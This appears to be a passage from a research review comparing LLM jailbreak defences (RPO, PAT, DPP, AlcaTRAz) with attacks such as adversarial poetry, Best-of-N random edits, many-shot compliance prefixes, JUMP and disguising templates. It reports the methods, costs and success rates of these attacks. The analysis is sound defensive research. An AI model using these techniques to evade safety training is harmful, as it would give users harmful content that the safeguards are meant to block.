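Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on HarmBench to its unfamiliar attacks and broader range of requests, such as those involving copyright. But PAIR was one of the three attacks used in training, so unfamiliarity can't explain these figures. The broader range of requests may explain them, or the two benchmarks may differ in how PAIR is run and judged. Either way, the 6% for GPT-4 is a poor guide to how well the suffix would work elsewhere.

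The hand-written template is another awkward case because it was in the training set, yet its success rate on Vicuna fell only from 79% to 70%, while simple paraphrasing brought it down to 15%. Llama 2 already refused every prompt made with the template, so including it in training probably did little to guide the search.

RPO's suffix adds 20 tokens to each prompt. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores conversations out of ten, GPT-4's score fell from 9.32 to 9.20 and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96. The models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their answers, mainly when the user's prompt was short, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer prompts.

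They also derive a lower bound on the benefit against an attack that was not in training. I would put little weight on this bound because a stronger new attack raises the guaranteed benefit in the printed formula but may lower it according to the accompanying text. The suffix held up in Zhou and colleagues' own tests against attackers who knew about it, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated it with stronger attacks of that kind in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

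### Objectives that include harmless prompts

RPO's objective does not reward useful answers to harmless questions, so a suffix that made the model refuse everything would score very well. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but two other methods from 2024 make usefulness part of the search.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, train two strings against each other. A 20-token attack string follows the harmful request, and a 15-token defence string goes in front of it. The program updates the attack string to make compliance more likely, then the defence string to make refusal more likely, and repeats this for 100 rounds. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) uses the same greedy token search as GCG for both strings, but the defence string d has to minimise a mixed loss:

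$$\alpha\,L(\text{good answer}\mid d\oplus b)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\text{refusal}\mid d\oplus q\oplus a)$$

Here b is a benign question, q a harmful request, a the attack string, and L the negative log-probability of the desired response. The weight α balances the two aims. Mo and colleagues found that a smaller α or a longer defence string makes the model more robust but less useful. They used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 benign questions that people had typed into Bing.

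A defence string tuned on the protected model itself cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Of the five, only GCG resembles the attack used in training, so the string also worked against other kinds of attack, at least on AdvBench requests. MMLU scores fell by 0.3 points, and MT-Bench scores rose slightly. In the same experiment, SmoothLLM left an average attack success rate of 24.8% on Vicuna and cut the MMLU score from 51.2 to 39.3. Strings tuned on one model also protected others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

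Mo and colleagues designed PAT mainly for attackers who can't see the defence string, and they consider full robustness against an informed attacker an ideal rather than a practical goal. They also tested attackers who knew both the defence and the model's parameters. With that knowledge, four attacks succeeded on 18% to 37% of requests to the protected Vicuna, compared with 1% to 5% when the attacker didn't know the defence and 55% to 92% with no defence.

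RPO and PAT both produce strings that are mostly unreadable, so an operator can't tell by looking at one why it works or what side effects it might have. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, search for a suffix in ordinary English instead. They score each candidate d by

$$S=\alpha\,\log P(\text{refusal}\mid q\oplus d)+\beta\,\log P(\text{good answer}\mid b\oplus d)$$

and look for the highest total. The search for a Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) borrows its genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, the attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks:

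1. A person writes a first version, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times to create a population.
2. The program scores every candidate on a pair of prompts, one harmful and one benign, and keeps the best.
3. It replaces some words with synonyms, favouring words that appear in high-scoring candidates.
4. It swaps sentences between candidates and has GPT-4 revise a few of the results.
5. It repeats this with further pairs, drawn from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

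The weights depend on the model. Xiong and colleagues gave helpfulness ten times the weight of refusal for Llama 2, which already refuses readily, and reversed the ratio for Mistral-7B, which refuses much less.

On Llama-2-7B, DPP lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 81.4% to 83.0%. But the 83.0% comes from the best of three runs, each with a different starting text. The suffixes from the other two runs stopped attacks about equally well but lowered the win rate to 74.6% and 70.7%, so the usual result was some loss of quality. On Mistral, DPP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0% and the win rate from 90.3% to 75.1%.

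The suffix for Llama 2, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," doesn't mention safety. The suffix for Mistral reads "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." Both are readable, but it is hard to say why either should stop a jailbreak. The second also makes Mistral's 2.0% less certain. For at least three of the six attacks, responses were judged against a list of refusal phrases that included "I'm sorry", so a response that opened with those words and then gave the harmful answer would have counted as a successful defence. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

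| | RPO | PAT | DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 20-token suffix | 15-token prefix | readable suffix |
| Search | greedy, with gradients | greedy, with gradients | genetic, with rewrites by GPT-4 |
| Harmful requests in training | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Benign prompts in training | none | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks in training | GCG, PAIR, one template | an attack string trained in turn | none |

Xiong and colleagues also retested the RPO suffix that Zhou and colleagues had released for Llama 2. With the suffix in place, GCG succeeded 19% of the time, AutoDAN 28%, and an attack that supplies examples of compliance 42%. A second released suffix, trained on the less cautious model Starling-7B, did very little on that model. GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, and AutoDAN's from 99% to 98%. This resembles the failure of paraphrasing on Alpaca. RPO seems to strengthen a model's existing tendency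 to refuse, so it helps little when that tendency is weak. DPP did much better on a model that seldom refused, but it made the model's answers to users worse.

All these figures come from models that are now two or three generations old. Researchers still refer to the methods, and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that process both images and text, includes DPP among the defences it describes.

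### AlcaTRAz and its rule tree

Reš and colleagues apply the same idea to the words of the prompt. Their method needs no gradients or token probabilities, so the search can run on any model that returns text. It produces a rule in the form of a small tree whose nodes specify a position in the prompt and an edit to make there.

Each edit inserts characters before a token, after it, or on both sides, and never deletes or replaces anything the user wrote. The characters come from a fixed set of punctuation marks and symbols that almost every tokeniser can represent. Positions are relative to the prompt's length, so an anchor at 0.5 falls at token 6 of a 12-token prompt and at token 200 of a 400-token prompt. The rule does not edit the first or last 5% of the prompt, keeps its anchors at least four tokens apart, and can add at most 60% to the prompt's length in tokens, or one token if the prompt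 is very short.

The search looks for the rule tree R that maximises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(M(T_R(p_i)),g_i\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|T_R(p_i)|-|p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

where p_i is a jailbreak prompt, g_i the harmful request behind it, and |p| the length of a prompt in tokens. The judge J in this case gives a score from 0 (no answer, or an unrelated one) to 10 (a complete answer to the harmful request). The first sum rewards rules that lower the harm score, and the second penalises rules that make prompts longer.

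With λ set to 0.01, a rule that makes a prompt 60% longer, the most allowed, loses only 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 points on that prompt, so almost any reduction in the harm score outweighs the length penalty. In practice the penalty can do little more than break ties, and the hard limit of 60% is the main restraint on the edits. As with RPO, the objective has no term for benign prompts. Reš and colleagues left one out to avoid a second set of model calls for every candidate, and relied on the limits on length to keep prompts usable.

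Because the edits are discrete and the model is a black box, the search has no gradient to follow. Genetic programming needs only a score for each tree. It starts with 50 random trees and tests each one on 230 training prompts, made up of ten cybersecurity requests in their plain form and under each of 22 attacks. It picks each parent by drawing three trees and taking the best. It then swaps branches between parents, and randomly moves an anchor, changes an edit or redraws some characters. The two best trees go into the next generation unchanged. Swapping branches makes sense if a good edit in one part of a prompt remains good when combined with an edit elsewhere.

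The cost of the search is easy to work out:

$$50\times 230\times 105=1{,}207{,}500$$

AlcaTRAz's search makes about 1.2 million calls to the target model and as many to the judge. The calls to the target model alone are nearly five times the number of queries GCG uses for a single suffix. But SmoothLLM with ten copies makes nine more model calls per prompt than AlcaTRAz does, so AlcaTRAz would make up for its search after about 134,000 prompts, leaving aside the judge's calls. A busy service receives that many quickly. In terms of model calls, at least, the argument for searching once is strong, provided the rule doesn't need frequent replacement. Reš and colleagues say that it may need to be evolved again periodically as attacks change.

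### Results on 33 models

Reš and colleagues tested one rule on 33 open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They applied the 22 attacks to 1,120 harmful requests and also sent the plain requests, which gave nearly 850,000 scored responses for each defence. They measured benign utility with 1,120 short questions from Quora. The judge was the same one that had guided the search.

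AlcaTRAz was compared with three other defences. RA-LLM randomly drops tokens, Goal Prioritization adds an instruction that puts safety before helpfulness, and Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. A high benign score means the model gave full, direct answers.

| Defence | Mean harm score | Harm scores 8–10 | Harm scores 0–2 | Mean benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
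| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz lowered the mean harm score by about a third and nearly halved the share of severe responses, but scores on benign questions fell by 0.27 points. This is the best evidence so far that a single learned rule can help across many models without retraining. But Reš and colleagues don't name the model they ran the search on, so readers can't tell how different the 33 models were from it.

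Half of the responses were refusals or close to it, but a large minority remained fully harmful, with more than a quarter still scoring 8 or higher. An operator who can't tolerate any severe response would gain little from the lower mean.

The comparison with Llama Guard is hard to use because the filter blocked nearly every harmless Quora question, and nobody would deploy it in that state. Reš and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their thresholds and implementation. The comparison with RA-LLM is more informative. RA-LLM preserved benign answers about as well as AlcaTRAz, but its mean harm score was a point higher. Reš and colleagues also scored each defence by adding its reduction in harm score to its change in benign score. By this measure, AlcaTRAz came first in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack, and RA-LLM in 23.5%.

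The effect varied widely between attacks. The median harm score fell from 9 to 2 for one cipher attack, and from 9 to 3 for an attack that cites invented authorities. For ciphers, the score may have fallen because stray punctuation corrupted the encoded text and the model could no longer decode it. The judge would give the confused answer a low score, just as it would a refusal.

An attack called "randomsearch", which optimises a suffix by trial and error, largely withstood the defence, with its median score falling only from 10 to 8. Reš and colleagues point out that an attacker can re-optimise such a suffix against small changes. That matters for real deployments but can't explain this result, because the test used prompts fixed in advance. In the JailbreakBench experiments, an attack that joined a written template to a suffix found by random search still worked after all non-dictionary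 words were deleted. If this is the same attack, the template may again have kept it effective.

The benign test was also easy for a rule that adds punctuation, because both people and models can read a short factual question with a few stray brackets in it. But in code, a stray bracket or quotation mark may change what the program does. Reš and colleagues did not test code, structured data, long documents or conversations, and they say the benign result should not be extended to those inputs.

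### Whether the search was needed

None of these results show that the 1.2 million calls were worthwhile. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a learned rule works, but not that learning is necessary. They did not compare the learned rule with random punctuation insertion at the same budget, a handwritten template, or a rule tree produced without search. They call this comparison the decisive missing experiment.

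Random insertion could plausibly explain much of AlcaTRAz's benefit. SmoothLLM's random edits already disrupt many attacks, and AlcaTRAz may add far more material than the 10% of characters that SmoothLLM usually changes. The published figures don't show how much the search contributes beyond random insertion. If random punctuation at AlcaTRAz's budget brought the mean harm score down to 4.6, the search would account for about a tenth of a point. If random punctuation only brought it down to 6, the search would account for most of the benefit.

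Reš and colleagues' choice of rival methods doesn't settle whether learning in advance helps. They left out SmoothLLM because they considered its character edits almost a variant of AlcaTRAz, and chose RA-LLM as a more distinct method. But isolating the effect of learning requires a comparison with a near-variant that doesn't learn. On four of the 22 attacks, including randomsearch, RA-LLM's random deletions had the better combined score on most models, though by narrow margins. This hints that a learned position is not always better than a random one.

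Some of the evidence should be easy to obtain. The search began with 50 random rule trees, so the best of those could go through the same tests as the final rule. A plot of the score over the 105 generations would show how much the search improved on its starting point and whether the score had levelled off. Reš and colleagues report neither, and they say they set the number of generations as a fixed budget early in development and did not tune it.

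The 2024 work partly answers the question for added text, because it compares learned text with hand-written instructions. On Llama 2, learning seems to have mattered little for safety. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a written reminder to put safety first cut the average attack success rate to 1.4%, compared with 0.8% for PAT. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the difference was mainly in usefulness. A one-sentence reminder had an attack success rate of 6.3% and a win rate of 64.8%, while the best DPP suffix had 3.8% and 83.0%. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time with the reminder and 2.0% with DPP, though the reminder kept the win rate at 88.8%. Even allowing for the keyword judge, that gap is large enough to suggest that a search can find wording a person would not have thought of. It is not yet known whether a search can also find better places for punctuation.

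## The case that transformations make attacks cheaper

Attackers can use the same kinds of rewriting and search as defenders. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests, most of them direct instructions in ordinary prose. The model learns language from a much wider range of text, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, follow earlier researchers in calling this gap mismatched generalisation. They also blame competing objectives for failures to refuse, where a prompt sets a task the model is trained to do well, such as interpreting a text, and this conflicts with its training to refuse. If they are right, changing the form of a refused request can make the model less likely to refuse it. The slight rise in compliance with plain harmful requests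 under retokenisation is weak evidence for this.

An attack accelerator is a transformation that lowers the number of queries or the computation needed per successful attack. It can be a fixed rewrite, which needs about one extra model call per request, or random variation, which needs many queries on every request. It can also be a rewrite that the attacker learns on sample requests and then reuses, which takes a lot of effort once and little afterwards.

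### What a higher success rate saves

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A rewrite that raises p from 0.02 to 0.10 therefore cuts the average from 50 attempts to 10.

A learned rewrite also has to make up for the queries used to learn it. If learning it takes C queries and it then saves s queries per request, it breaks even after C/s requests. A rewrite that takes 5,000 queries to learn and saves 50 per request breaks even after 100 requests, or after 125 if it saves 40, as in the example above. An attacker who wants only one answer gains nothing from learning such a rewrite. Neither does an attacker whose rewrite stops working after 80 requests because the developer has updated the model.

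The formula 1/p can badly underestimate the average number of tries needed per success when p is an average over different requests. Suppose each try succeeds 19% of the time for half the requests and 1% of the time for the other half. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives 10 tries. But the easy requests need about 5 tries and the hard ones 100, so the true average is about 53.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured this spread on small open models using many random variations of AdvBench requests. Most of the variation was random noise added to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, though character edits gave a similar pattern. Both kinds of average can be calculated from the fitted values. Two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, have nearly the same mean success rate, about 5% per try, so 1/p gives about 20 tries for each. Averaging the expected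 tries over requests gives about 25 for the smaller model and about 380 for the larger one, where a few very resistant requests account for most of the tries.

These figures are tries per response that a judge flagged as harmful, so they depend on the judge. The judge used in Biroli's main fits flagged 4.4% of responses, or one in 23 tries, while another flagged 0.3% of the same responses, or one in 333. When people checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they considered only 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

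### Rewriting requests as poetry

The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers in Italy had used poetry to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. The poetry study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), covers 25 models from nine providers. The figure of 31 matches the later benchmark by Galisai and colleagues, which shares some authors with the poetry study but uses other literary styles.

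Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into verse under a fixed instruction. They didn't revise the poems or adapt them to any target. Each target model received every request once in prose and once in verse, and three judge models voted on each response. The average attack success rate was 8.1% for prose and 43.1% for verse.

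| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The title describes the method as universal, but its effect varies enormously between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with verse (0.6%) than with prose (2.3%), so the rewrite would have made an attack on that model harder. Within some model families, the smaller models resisted better. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may not understand what the poem is asking for, in which case its low compliance rate would be weak evidence about its safety training.

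The study sent each prompt only once, so it doesn't show how many queries verse saves. If all the requests were equally hard, about seven tries in prose would be as likely to succeed as one in verse. They surely aren't, so the real number is probably higher, but only sending the prose requests repeatedly could establish the number. The judges also counted a response as unsafe if it engaged willingly with a harmful request, even without practical detail. Some of the successes may be of little use to an attacker, although human labels on 600 responses largely matched the judges' labels.

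The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time on average and 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence about verse because the study gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. A table caption also calls the poems the "top 20", which suggests that the researchers selected them.

Poetry seems to be one example of a broader weakness. Galisai and colleagues had a model rewrite AILuminate requests in five other styles, including bureaucratic language, scholastic theology and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, from 37% for stream of consciousness to 65% for theology. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate of any provider, at 17%. However, each rewritten prompt also asked the target model to interpret or translate the text, so the experiment can't show how much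 of the increase came from the style and how much from the competing task.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs (2025)* links the poetry result to the same explanation, that refusals generalise poorly beyond instructional prose. Bisconti and colleagues are more cautious and say they have not established whether metaphor, metre, unusual wording or the narrative frame weakens refusal.

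### Random variation with repeated tries

An attacker with a larger budget can try many slightly different versions of a request until one works, instead of relying on a single fixed rewrite. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this using random capitals, scrambled letters and small character changes, much like the edits SmoothLLM uses for defence. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers read every response that their classifier had flagged, which makes these figures more reliable than most.

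With so many tries, the attacks might have succeeded through repetition alone, so Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. The third column below is calculated from the ratios they report.

| Target | 500 varied tries | 500 plain tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | about 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | about 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |

So the variation itself helped a good deal. It also helped at a sampling temperature of 0, when the model's answers hardly vary. Altering images and audio produced similar gains.

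The attack is also cheap. With up to 100 tries per request, it succeeded on half the requests to GPT-4o and cost $9. If the $9 covers all 159 requests, each success cost about 11 cents.

But the attacker learns little they can reuse. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, the prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. They also found no pattern that distinguished successful edits from failed ones. The attacker has to start a new series of tries for each request, and hard requests may take a great many.

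Researchers disagree about how long an attack's success rate follows a power law as the number of tries grows. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to results from 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Biroli finds no fixed power law, because the rate at which further tries reduce the share of requests still refused keeps changing. A model that lets difficulty vary between requests predicted the results of 10,000 tries from the first 100 better than a power law did. The two findings are compatible over a tenfold increase in tries, but forecasts much further ahead depend on which curve is right.

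Hughes and colleagues also combined random variation with a reusable prefix. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used a long series of example conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Together with random variation, it reached a 74% success rate after 274 tries instead of about 6,000, or 22 times fewer. (The paper gives a 28-fold improvement, which doesn't match these two numbers.)

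Whether this saves money depends on the length of the prefix, which contains 100 examples. If each example took 200 tokens, the prefix would add 20,000 tokens to every query, and 274 queries would use about 5.5 million tokens. Six thousand short queries of 300 tokens each, including the answer, would use 1.8 million. The prefix reduces the number of queries, which matters if the provider limits or monitors them, but on these assumed lengths it requires more computation.

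### Prompts learned from a sample: JUMP and DUMP

Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, move the search to the beginning. Their method, JUMP, looks for a set Q of added texts that together cover as many requests as possible. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{Q}\sum_{x}\min_{q\in Q}\;-\log P(\text{compliance}\mid x\oplus q)$$

where x is a sample request and ⊕ again joins two texts. The inner minimum means that each request needs only one text in the set that works on it. The set has 50 members, and the program tunes each on its own random batch of 20 requests. A single text tuned for all requests did much worse. On held-out requests it succeeded only 6.7% of the time on Llama 2 and 1.0% on Llama 3 in one try, compared with 26.0% and 19.2% for the set.

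The requests come from AdvBench, split as in AdvPrompter, an earlier method. Hsu and colleagues don't state the sizes, but their percentages fit 312 requests for training and 104 for testing. The table shows how often attacks succeeded within ten tries, as judged by Llama Guard. JUMP* is the basic version, and JUMP++ starts from handwritten templates and favours more natural text.

| Target | JUMP*, training | JUMP*, held out | JUMP++, training | JUMP++, held out |
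|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.3% | 39.4% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 81.7% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 95.2% |

The learned texts work about as well on new requests as on the ones used to find them. They must work on new requests to speed up later attacks, but the new requests tested come from the same benchmark and may closely resemble the old ones.

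Some texts also transferred to closed models. A set tuned on Llama 3, starting from templates written for AutoDAN, succeeded within ten tries on 51.9% of held-out requests to GPT-4 and 82.7% to GPT-4o. When the search started from Hsu and colleagues' own templates, the rates were 8.7% and 15.4%, so the starting text matters. The search method matters too, because AutoDAN's own method reached only 9.6% and 20.2% from the AutoDAN templates.

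JUMP requires more work per request than its ten tries. It first measures how likely the target is to comply under each of the 50 texts, then tries the ten most promising. The scoring takes up to 50 additional passes and requires access to token probabilities, so on a closed model the attacker has to rank the texts with a substitute.

Hsu and colleagues allowed JUMP's search up to 150,000 seconds, or nearly 42 hours, on one GPU. In their defence experiments, they allowed AutoDAN 300 seconds per request against an undefended model. If both used their full time, JUMP would save time only after 500 requests, more than the training and test sets contain together. An attacker with thousands of requests would still save time. But Hsu and colleagues don't report how often the plain requests succeed within ten tries, so their results don't show how much JUMP saves over simple repetition.

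The same search can produce defensive text. Hsu and colleagues call this version DUMP and train it on AutoDAN's handwritten templates, filled with requests from the training set. DUMP adds many learned texts to an incoming prompt and selects the least harmful option. They tested it only against AutoDAN, on two models. On held-out requests, it lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 93% to 72% on Vicuna and from 91% to 80% on Mistral, while SmoothLLM left it at 86% and 92%. On training requests, the rates with DUMP were similar, at 66% and 80%. The percentages are whole numbers, so the number of requests tested can't be worked out from them.

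DUMP's results are much less impressive than JUMP's, but the comparison is uneven because AutoDAN seems to have run its search with the defence in place, which is a harder test for a defence than a static evaluation. However, the defence used 50 variants of every prompt, and the experiment did not measure how well the model answered harmless prompts, so even this modest protection may require a lot of computation and make the model less useful.

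### Comparison with plain repetition

Luo and Han compared 19 attacks with plain repetition at equal query budgets, using 100 JailbreakBench requests. The four attacks below use a language model to write or revise prompts. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, PAP uses persuasion, GPTFuzzer varies handwritten templates, and TAP uses the branching search described earlier. Each had 80 queries per request.

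| Method | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 98% | 9% | 27% | 67% | 11% | 9% |
| ReNeLLM | 91% | 81% | 91% | 95% | 87% | 12% |
| PAP | 70% | 42% | 94% | 59% | 41% | 3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 73% | 39% | 79% | 69% | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 75% | 34% | 33% | 78% | 36% | 17% |

On Vicuna, repetition beats all four attacks, so none of them is an accelerator there at this budget. A paper that tested them only on Vicuna, without the repetition baseline, could have presented any of them as a success. On GPT-4o, all four beat repetition, ReNeLLM by 76 points. On Claude Sonnet 4, repetition beats two of them, and ReNeLLM leads repetition by only three requests out of 100.

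Of all 19 attacks, 13 did better than repetition on GPT-4o but only 6 did on Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the largest gains came from fixed templates that disguise the request as another kind of task. With 36 queries, the best of these templates succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for repetition. It needed no model to write new prompts and had less than half as many queries as ReNeLLM.

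The figures for GPT-4o also show that a rewrite can do more than reduce the number of tries an attack needs. Within 5 tries, 7% of plain requests succeeded. If every request had the same chance on each try, about 69% would succeed within 80, but Luo and Han measured 11%. Most requests hardly ever succeed, so repetition soon stops helping. When a rewrite works on one of these resistant requests, repeating the original might not have succeeded in any practical number of tries.

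Two attacks that send the same number of queries can need different amounts of computation, because the query count leaves out the work done by the model that writes the prompts. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, instead count the arithmetic operations needed to produce an attack. They also add a protective system prompt and a filter against improbable text, and adapt each attack to the filter. The attack with the best combination of success and computation joined a handwritten template to a suffix found by random search. It succeeded on 82% of requests on average across ten open models, while PAIR succeeded on 13%. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 17%, compared with the 88% its designers had reported. The requests, the attacking model and the system prompt all differed between the two tests,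 so PAIR's low query count in the original test doesn't apply here.

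## When the same transformation protects and when it weakens

Random character changes can be used to stop attacks, as in SmoothLLM, or to help them succeed, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking. Both methods worked in their designers' tests, so the type of edit alone doesn't determine whether the attacker or the defender benefits. That depends more on how the attacker found the prompt and what the system does with the altered text. Image recognition researchers encountered the same problem several years earlier, and the evidence from that field is clearer.

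### Random resizing in image recognition

An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that needs no training. It resizes each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then adds random amounts of blank padding around the edges to bring it to 331 by 331. This can produce 12,528 different versions of an image.

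The defence worked well against attackers who didn't know about it. One attack that refines the pixels over many steps cut a network's accuracy to 0%, and random resizing restored it to 96.9%. Against a cruder attack that changes the pixels in a single step, accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 65.1%. Xie and colleagues explain that a many-step attack overfits to the exact network used to create it. Similarly, in text, SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG prompts but far fewer PAIR prompts. Xie and colleagues also considered an attacker who optimises against all 12,528 patterns at once, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible".

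Several of the same researchers then used almost the same transformation in an attack, described in Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. The attacker alters an image to fool networks they have, hoping it will also fool networks they don't have. At each step, the program may randomly resize and pad the image before working out which pixels to change. The changes therefore have to work at many sizes and positions, and depend less on one network's quirks. When the attacker used one network, the attack's success rate against a different, undefended network rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. With eight networks, success against the 2017 defence rose from 35.6% to 58.4%, and to 69.8% with a further improvement to the search. Success also rose from 14.0% to 22.7% against a defence that removes noise from images, so the attacker did not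 need to match the defender's transformation exactly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke the random-resizing defence completely. Their attack maximises the average success over the random transformations T, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\nabla_x f(T(x))\big]$$

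Here f measures how strongly the network favours the wrong label. At each step, the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a sample of transformations instead of computing it over all 12,528. The strongest attack the defence's designers tried left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network on all ten random draws.

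The same reversal occurs with backdoors, where an attacker plants altered images in the training data so that a small mark, the trigger, later makes the network give a chosen label. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that shrinking and padding the test images cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1.6%. When the attacker randomly flipped, shrank and padded the planted images during training, the rate returned to 100%. With another backdoor trained this way, the defence raised the attacker's success rate from 86.0% on untouched images to 97.2% on images shrunk by two pixels and padded.

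Attackers can also learn which transformations to use. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, trained a network to choose a combination of them for each image. Against eleven defences, they report average gains over earlier attacks of 15.88% when the search for an attack used one network and 5.87% when it used several.

In all of these experiments, the transformation T protected a model from attacks whose search didn't include it. Such a search maximises J(M(x)), which does nothing to keep x effective after T changes it. To keep x effective, an attacker can instead maximise the average of J(M(T(x))). The same reasoning applies to prompts, but the figures don't carry over, because images are easier to attack when pixels can change smoothly and text can't.

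### What happens to the best possible attack

For an attacker with unlimited time and knowledge, a simple transformation of the prompt can't make things easier. Take one harmful request and let 𝒳 be the set of all prompts that a user may send. Let V(x) be the expected value of J(M(x)), the average judge score over the model's random sampling. Then

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} V(T(x))\;\le\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} V(x)$$

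The proof takes two steps:

1. For any prompt x, T(x) is also a prompt, and the attacker could have sent it directly to the undefended model. V(T(x)) is therefore one of the values over which the right-hand side takes its maximum, and can't exceed it.
2. If T is random, the defended score for x is an average of V(T(x)) over the possible draws. An average can't exceed its largest member, which step 1 already covers.

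The result needs several conditions:

- The attacker must be able to send anything that T can produce. If users may send at most 1,000 tokens and T lengthens their prompts to 1,500, some of its outputs were previously out of reach.
- The scores must be expected values. In a single run, the defended model may give a worse answer by chance.
- T must not add privileged text. A safety instruction in the system prompt, which only the operator can write, may change how the model treats everything after it. BPE-dropout also falls outside the result, because it can give the model token sequences that a user can't produce by typing.
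- The system must return the model's answer to a single T(x). Suppose the best prompt succeeds 70% of the time. A majority vote over 11 copies that each succeed at that rate returns a harmful answer about 92% of the time.

The two sides are equal if the attacker can send some prompt that T turns into one of the best attack prompts on every draw, for instance because T always leaves a best prompt unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found such a case in Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. They constructed adversarial images that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have returned unaltered. The real version did alter them, so they needed a second attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time. In a simpler example, Li and colleagues found that flipping images from left to right stopped two backdoors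 but had no effect on a third, whose trigger was symmetrical.

A random transformation T lowers the attacker's highest possible success rate only if, for every prompt the attacker could send, T at least sometimes produces a prompt less effective than the best original one. This is hard to achieve against readable attacks, because the defender also wants T to preserve the meaning of ordinary requests.

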